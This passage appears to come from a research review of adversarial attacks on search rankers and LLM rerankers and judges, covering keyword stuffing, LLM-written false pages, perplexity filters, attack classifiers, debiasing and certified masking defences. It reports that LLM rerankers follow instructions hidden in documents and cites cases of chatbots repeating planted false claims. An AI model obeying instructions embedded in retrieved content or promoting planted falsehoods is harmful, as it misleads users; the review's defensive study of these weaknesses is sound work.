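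Yu and colleagues interpret the grades of 1 and 2 as a failure to recognise answers that lack the query's words. That is probably too harsh. A one-sentence answer followed by an irrelevant passage fits the definition of a 2, and "orange cyprinids" is an unusual way to describe a goldfish. The results for the other two versions are stronger evidence, because neither version contained an answer, so the correct grade was 0.

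Overrating may be mostly a problem of older and smaller models. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that some LLMs call too many documents relevant, while larger, more modern ones are too strict. A stricter judge should reject more keyword stuffing, but it might still accept a page that answers the query fully but wrongly, because the usual scale is based on whether the page gives an exact answer and has no criterion for truth. One of Alaofi and colleagues' three prompts told the judge to consider the page's trustworthiness, but they tested it on irrelevant passages, not false answers.

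### Whether LLM rerankers use what they know

A prompted LLM reranker is the ranker most likely to give some weight to correctness. Unlike a ranker trained for similarity, it keeps all of its LLM's factual knowledge. It also processes several documents together, so a false page may stand out by contradicting the rest.

Chen, Long and colleagues (2025) ran what is probably the closest published test, in *SciRerankBench*. They had an LLM rewrite relevant scientific passages so that key numbers, names or causal relationships were wrong. Human annotators rated the rewritten passages 4.94 out of 5 for fluency and 1.17 for factual accuracy. Each question came with 90 ordinary candidate passages and 10 false ones, and the researchers measured what share of the relevant passages each reranker placed in its top ten. A random order would put 10% there.

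When the ten misleading passages contained false facts, ColBERT's rate was 43.47%, and that of LLM2Vec, which makes embeddings with a large language model, was 33.72%. Cross-encoders did better. The rates were similar when the misleading passages were on topic but lacked an answer, at 45.17% for ColBERT and 33.04% for LLM2Vec. False facts therefore caused about as much trouble as missing answers, so the low rates may reflect a general difficulty with similar passages rather than a specific inability to detect falsehoods.

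LLM2Vec encodes the query and the passage separately, so its result is weak evidence of how a prompted reranker that reads them together would behave. Chen and colleagues planned to test one, RankGPT, but left it out because the full run would have taken about 1,611 hours.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a current LLM reranker demotes false pages on subjects it knows about. Research on LLMs in other roles suggests that knowledge gives only partial protection. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at recognising realistic misinformation fell from 96.0% to 58.8% when the researchers supplied their most effective fabricated evidence. Simpler fabricated evidence lowered it only to 94.0%, so the effect depends heavily on the quality of the false text. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 LLMs in about 670,000 trials and found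 that they did not give more weight to claims that were closer to the truth. Outside evidence helped them most when they already had the right answer.

These LLMs had to decide what was true, whereas a reranker usually has to decide what is relevant. An LLM that follows this instruction literally could recognise that a page is false and still rank it first. TREC gives its human assessors similar instructions. But an LLM might instead treat a false answer as no answer. A good test would use pairs of pages that differ only in whether the answer is true, on some questions that the LLM gets right without help and others that it gets wrong. A clear advantage for the true page only on the questions the LLM gets right would show that the LLM's knowledge affects the ranking, while a win rate of about half in both groups would show that it has no effect.

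LLM rerankers have other weaknesses unrelated to truth. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) attributes part of their errors to the order of the input documents. Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had their small models choose the more relevant of two passages. Swapping the passages changed the preference in 24–45% of pairs, though the models were right 85–93% of the time when their preference stayed the same. A false page could therefore move up or down because of where the first stage ranked it. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM rerankers also tend to follow instructions hidden in documents, and that larger models often do so more readily.

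### The ranker types compared

Matching the query semantically raises a passage's score with every type of ranker for which there is enough evidence to judge, but the kind of match needed differs. BM25 needs only the query's words. Embedding retrievers and cross-encoders usually favour a real answer, but superficial features can outweigh it. GPT-4o as a judge requires the passage to be about the query, as the few-shot documents were.

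| Ranker type | What sways it | Evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Query words, especially rare ones, and document length | Follows from the formula | How highly few-shot documents rank in a full collection |
| Embedding retriever | The subject's name early, often and in the query's wording; short text; query words in unrelated text | Paired tests on 250 questions; injection tests on five models; few-shot study | Few large or recent models; whole pages that differ only in truth |
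| Cross-encoder | Query words, usually most effective near the start; text written for the query | Injection tests on four models; few-shot study | Mostly small models; whole pages that differ only in truth |
| LLM reranker | Order of the documents; hidden instructions; adversarial sentences, though RankZephyr resisted these better than cross-encoders did | Tests of order and of hidden instructions; one transfer experiment | Whether knowledge of the subject makes it demote false pages |
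| LLM relevance judge | Query words in passages already on topic; for some models, query words in any text; tolerance of unrelated sentences | Injection and grading tests on models from 2023 to 2025 | False answers that are fully on topic; current large models |

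## Defences, and what limits the attack in deployed search

Most published defences target attacks that edit an existing page. These edits often leave traces, such as odd wording, a sentence that doesn't belong, or a few words that account for most of the gain in score. A false page that an LLM writes from scratch for a particular query may have none of these, so a defence that works well against edited pages may do nothing against it.

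### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects documents whose perplexity exceeds a chosen threshold. It is suited to catching token-level attacks such as HotFlip, which produce strings of unrelated words. Tamber and Lin point out that attackers can easily evade it by choosing tokens more carefully.

Attacks that insert a whole sentence raise perplexity only moderately. In the training data Bigdeli and colleagues prepared for CRAFT, successful insertions raised average perplexity from 37.6 to 41.9 for mid-ranked passages and from 55.8 to 73.1 for bottom-ranked ones. The untouched bottom-ranked passages averaged higher perplexity than the altered mid-ranked ones, so a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of the altered passages would also reject many untouched ones.

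A page written entirely by an LLM is even harder to catch this way, because LLM text usually has lower perplexity than human text. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to measure the perplexity of human passages and of Llama 2's versions of them. The LLM versions had lower average perplexity in all 12 collections, including these five.

| Collection | Human passages | Llama 2's versions |
|---|---|---|
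| Online arguments (Touché-2020) | 32.81 | 22.50 |
| Finance questions (FiQA) | 31.09 | 17.79 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 15.04 | 11.14 |
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 10.60 | 9.39 |
| Scientific abstracts (SciFact) | 7.75 | 6.72 |

With a threshold of 25, the average human passage about finance would fail and the average LLM version would pass.

Reversing the filter to reject text with unusually low perplexity would not reliably separate LLM text from human text. The human-written scientific abstracts have lower perplexity than the LLM versions of web passages. Even within MS MARCO, a random LLM version has lower perplexity than a random human passage only about 58% of the time, if perplexity is roughly normally distributed. The reversed filter would also reject accurate pages that people had written with an LLM's help.

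### Classifiers trained on known attacks

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise passages with inserted text, both using ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type as BERT. The adversarial training examples were either irrelevant passages with the query or its main words added, or relevant passages with unrelated sentences added. The classifiers differed only in the source of those unrelated sentences. One used random sentences from the web, and the other used ToxiGen, a dataset of potentially hateful sentences written by a language model.

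The table shows the range of error rates across seven test sets.

| Error | Trained on web sentences | Trained on hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, finance text (FiQA) | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| False alarms, other text | 0.3–1.4% | 0.4–1.5% |
| Missed web sentences | 0.5–8.9% | 12.2–26.3% |
| Missed hateful sentences | 0.6–12.7% | 0.4–5.3% |
| Missed copies of the query | 0.0–2.2% | 0.0–11.6% |

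The classifier trained on hateful sentences missed up to 26.3% of the unfamiliar web sentences. It also wrongly flagged 12.6% of ordinary finance passages, perhaps because they come from users' posts, which are informal and sometimes coarse. The last row is more surprising, because both classifiers had the same training on inserted queries. Changing one part of the training data apparently made the classifier worse at a different task.

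Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem in a large collection. The first classifier's rate on MS MARCO is 1.2%, so it would wrongly flag about 106,000 of the 8.8 million passages. If one passage in 1,000 were adversarial and the classifier caught 99% of those, only about 8% of the passages it flagged would be adversarial.

All the adversarial examples contained text that didn't belong with the rest of the passage. A false page about the query has no such mismatch, so there is little reason to expect these classifiers to catch it. An operator could train a new classifier on false LLM-written pages, but it would have to distinguish them from accurate LLM-written pages, which differ mainly in whether their claims are true. A classifier that only learned to recognise LLM text would flag both.

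Tamber and Lin also tried a stricter prompt for GPT-4o as a relevance judge, with instructions to give a 0 to passages with harmful content irrelevant to the query and never to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content. On one set of queries, among passages with an inserted web sentence, the share given a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, but 89.5% still received at least a 2. Among passages with an inserted hateful sentence, the share given at least a 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. The stricter prompt made the judge somewhat less accurate overall, raising its average error against human grades from 0.563 to 0.637 of a grade. Neither instruction applies to a false answer, because such an answer is relevant to the query.

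### Correcting the preference for LLM text

Other researchers have tried to remove source bias from the ranker. Wang and colleagues estimate how much perplexity affects a retriever's score and subtract that effect:

$$\tilde{R} = \hat{R} - \beta_2 P$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the original score, *P* is the document's perplexity and β₂ is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. Estimating β₂ requires only 128 relevant passages and an LLM's rewrites of them. The retriever needs no retraining, and the operator can compute each document's perplexity in advance.

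Since β₂ is usually negative, the correction adds more to the score of less predictable text. Suppose β₂ is −0.5, an LLM page has a score of 10.2 and a perplexity of 2.0, and a human page has a score of 10.0 and a perplexity of 2.4. Both corrected scores are 11.2, so the LLM page no longer ranks higher. But a garbled page with a perplexity of 8 would gain 4 points. The correction could help the token-level attacks that a perplexity filter catches, so an operator who used the correction would probably need the filter as well.

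Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ on general web questions and tested the correction on three collections. The table averages their results over six retrievers. The bias columns give the absolute value of Relative Δ. Ranking quality is NDCG@3, which scores the first three results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top.

| Test collection | Bias before | Bias after | Change in ranking quality |
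|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions (DL19) | 28.5 | 11.7 | +0.1 |
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 54.1 | 24.2 | −2.0 |
| Scientific papers (SCIDOCS) | 8.4 | 19.0 | −0.5 |

The correction more than halved the bias on the first two collections. On scientific papers, where the bias was already small, it overcorrected, producing a larger bias towards human text. Ranking quality usually fell only slightly, but the retriever built on plain BERT lost 7.8 points on COVID-19 research. A single value of β₂ evidently doesn't suit every subject.

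Huang and colleagues tested two other methods. One takes the negative training examples from passages marked relevant to other queries, which nearly removes the average preference for LLM text. It lowered average NDCG@5, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.493 with standard training to 0.475. The score was unchanged on the main MS MARCO test and rose slightly on several other datasets, but it fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on DL19 and from 0.418 to 0.350 on online arguments.

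The other method works on a retriever that is already trained. Huang and colleagues average the shift from human passages to their LLM versions in the retriever's vectors, scale the result to length 1, and call it *n*. They then remove each passage vector's component in that direction:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot n)\,n$$

To test whether the direction carries over to new subjects, Huang and colleagues estimated it from 1,100 pairs of passages, none from the collection being tested. Averaged over 14 datasets, the share of the preference that remained ranged from 13% for ANCE to 68% for DRAGON. In a direct comparison on five datasets, this method left 51.2% of the bias, compared with 64.5% for Wang and colleagues' correction. It also reduced the preference for text by the newer Qwen3-32B in 23 of 25 tests. Huang and colleagues report no ranking-quality figures for this method, so whether it makes rankings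 worse is unknown.

None of these methods would do much against a false page that matches the query better than its rivals. In the earlier three-weight example, the false page led by 0.770 to 0.725, and it still leads by 0.680 to 0.645 if the weight on fluency is zero. Debiasing helps human authors who compete with LLM rewrites of their own pages, and it may decide some close contests between true and false pages. But it would also lower the scores of accurate LLM-written pages.

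### Guarantees against small edits

In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to prove that an attacker can't push a document into the top results by changing a limited number of words. Their method, which applies to the second stage of search, repeatedly scores a document with different randomly chosen words hidden, then averages the scores. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words, so a ranker built on it can cope with the gaps, especially after further training on masked text.

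If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of the masked copies will hide all of them. Those copies are identical to copies of the original document, so their scores can't change. For a document of *T* words, of which *k* stay visible and the attacker has changed *R*, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

Suppose a document has 20 words, the attacker changes two, and each copy shows only two. Then Δ is 1 − 153/190, or about 0.19. Each score is between 0 and 1, so the attacker can raise the average score by at most about 0.19. If the document in tenth place leads the one in eleventh by more than that, no change of two words can move the eleventh into the top ten. If each copy shows eight words, Δ rises to 0.65 and the guarantee is much weaker. Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the ranker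 less text to score.

The published theorem multiplies the limit by the probability of a single masking pattern, which appears to be a mistake. In a two-word text with one word visible at a time, changing one word can raise the average score by 0.5, but the theorem's formula allows at most 0.25. The procedure for certifying documents uses the same factor, so the paper's main result, a guarantee for over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content, may be overstated.

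The measured results don't depend on the proof. In tests where attackers changed at most 5% of each document, keyword stuffing succeeded 92.9% of the time against an ordinary BERT ranker, 33.3% when the defence hid 60% of the words, and 11.9% when it hid 90%. For PRADA, the rates were 78.6%, 33.3% and 23.8%. The paper labels these figures as defence success in its tables but treats them as attack success in its text. Hiding 60% of the words barely changed ranking quality on MS MARCO, lowering NDCG@10 from 40.4 to 40.3. With 100 masked copies of each document, however, reranking 100 candidates takes 10,000 runs of the network instead of 100.

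The guarantee doesn't cover few-shot adversarial prompting, because the attacker writes a new document and has no original to stay close to. Treating every word as changed makes *R* equal to *T* and Δ equal to 1, so the limit on the score disappears. Masking may not help in practice either. An edited page often ranks high because of a few words, which masking usually hides, while a page that addresses the query throughout will still have relevant words visible in most copies. Liu and colleagues tested only edited passages, so the size of this difference is unknown.

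### Ranking by correctness

An attacker who wants to mislead readers can't remove the false position from a page. A ranker that compares each page's position with a trusted answer can therefore work even when the false page is fluent and on topic.

Results from TREC's 2021 health track suggest that the benefit can be large. The best systems had the right answers and reordered pages by stance. Compared with BM25 plus a neural reranker, they cut the match with the harmful ordering by about three-quarters and raised the match with the helpful ordering by about half.

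A simple version of this method adds a fixed amount λ to the score of a page that agrees with the trusted answer and subtracts λ from the score of one that disagrees. A false page with a lead of *L* falls behind if 2λ exceeds *L*. In the earlier example, the false page led by 0.045, so a λ of 0.05 would put the accurate page ahead, 0.775 to 0.720. But if the trusted answer is wrong, the same adjustment increases the false page's lead to 0.145.

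The defence therefore depends on having correct answers. People had rewritten the TREC questions to fit the right answer, which isn't practical for every query on a public search engine. An operator could get answers from an LLM instead, but in Amirshahi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 got about three of the 27 general health questions wrong when it had no documents to read. A search system that relied on its answers would promote documents supporting the wrong side on those questions.

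Taking the answer from the search results creates a different problem, because the false pages may be among them. GPT-4.1 was right less than half the time when it had a single harmful page to read. A majority vote among the top results would be more robust to one false page, but an attacker can easily use an LLM to write many pages for the same query. Counting only a short list of trusted publishers would avoid this, but they would have little coverage of obscure subjects or new claims. Many questions also have no settled answer.

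Judging credibility from a page's text is unreliable. TREC's assessors had already rated the harmful pages in the few-shot study as credible, even though their answers were wrong. A publisher's record is harder to imitate than a careful tone, but a reputable publisher can still be wrong about a particular question.

### From a test pool to live search

On the open web, a false page has to clear several obstacles that the few-shot experiment left out. The search engine has to find and index the page, the first stage has to select it, and the final ranking has to place it near the top. The overall chance of success is

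$$P(\text{top}) = P(\text{indexed})\cdot P(\text{selected}\mid\text{indexed})\cdot P(\text{top}\mid\text{selected})$$

If a false page has a 50% chance of being indexed, a 40% chance of then passing the first stage and a 90% chance of reaching the top after that, its overall chance of reaching the top is 18%. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for LLM-written false pages. The help-defeat rate is closest to the last of the three chances, but it uses a pool of at most ten helpful pages.

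Other experiments cover only part of this process. Tamber and Lin's results for embedding retrievers are a fair test of the first stage, but their results for cross-encoders don't measure how often an altered passage would reach the cross-encoder in a full system.

Web search engines also use evidence from outside the page, such as links from other sites and the publisher's reputation. Suppose an operator adds 0.2 times a reputation score between 0 and 1 to each page's text score. An accurate page on a hospital's website has a reputation of 0.9, and a false page on a new website has 0.1. With the text scores from the earlier example, the accurate page wins 0.905 to 0.790. To win, the false page would need a text score more than 0.16 higher than the accurate page's, whereas any lead would be enough if the operator ranked on text alone.

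Search companies don't publish how much weight they give a site's reputation, so it is hard to say how often reputation would stop the attack. An attacker might get a page onto an established website that accepts outside contributions. Reputation matters less when no reputable publisher has covered the question.

Chatbots that search the web face the same problem. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had published a page on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

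Germain's experiment shows that a single new page on a minor website can be indexed, retrieved and treated as true very quickly. But nobody else had written about the subject, so the experiment doesn't show that such a page can outrank accurate ones. It also doesn't show whether LLM-written text has an advantage, since any readable text might have worked without competition.

In a larger case involving real misinformation, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their responses. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, so this isn't the error rate for ordinary questions. The network also publishes millions of articles a year, and the chatbots may have learned some of the claims in training instead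 of finding them through search. The 33% could therefore be due more to the volume of articles than to how highly a ranker would score any one of them.
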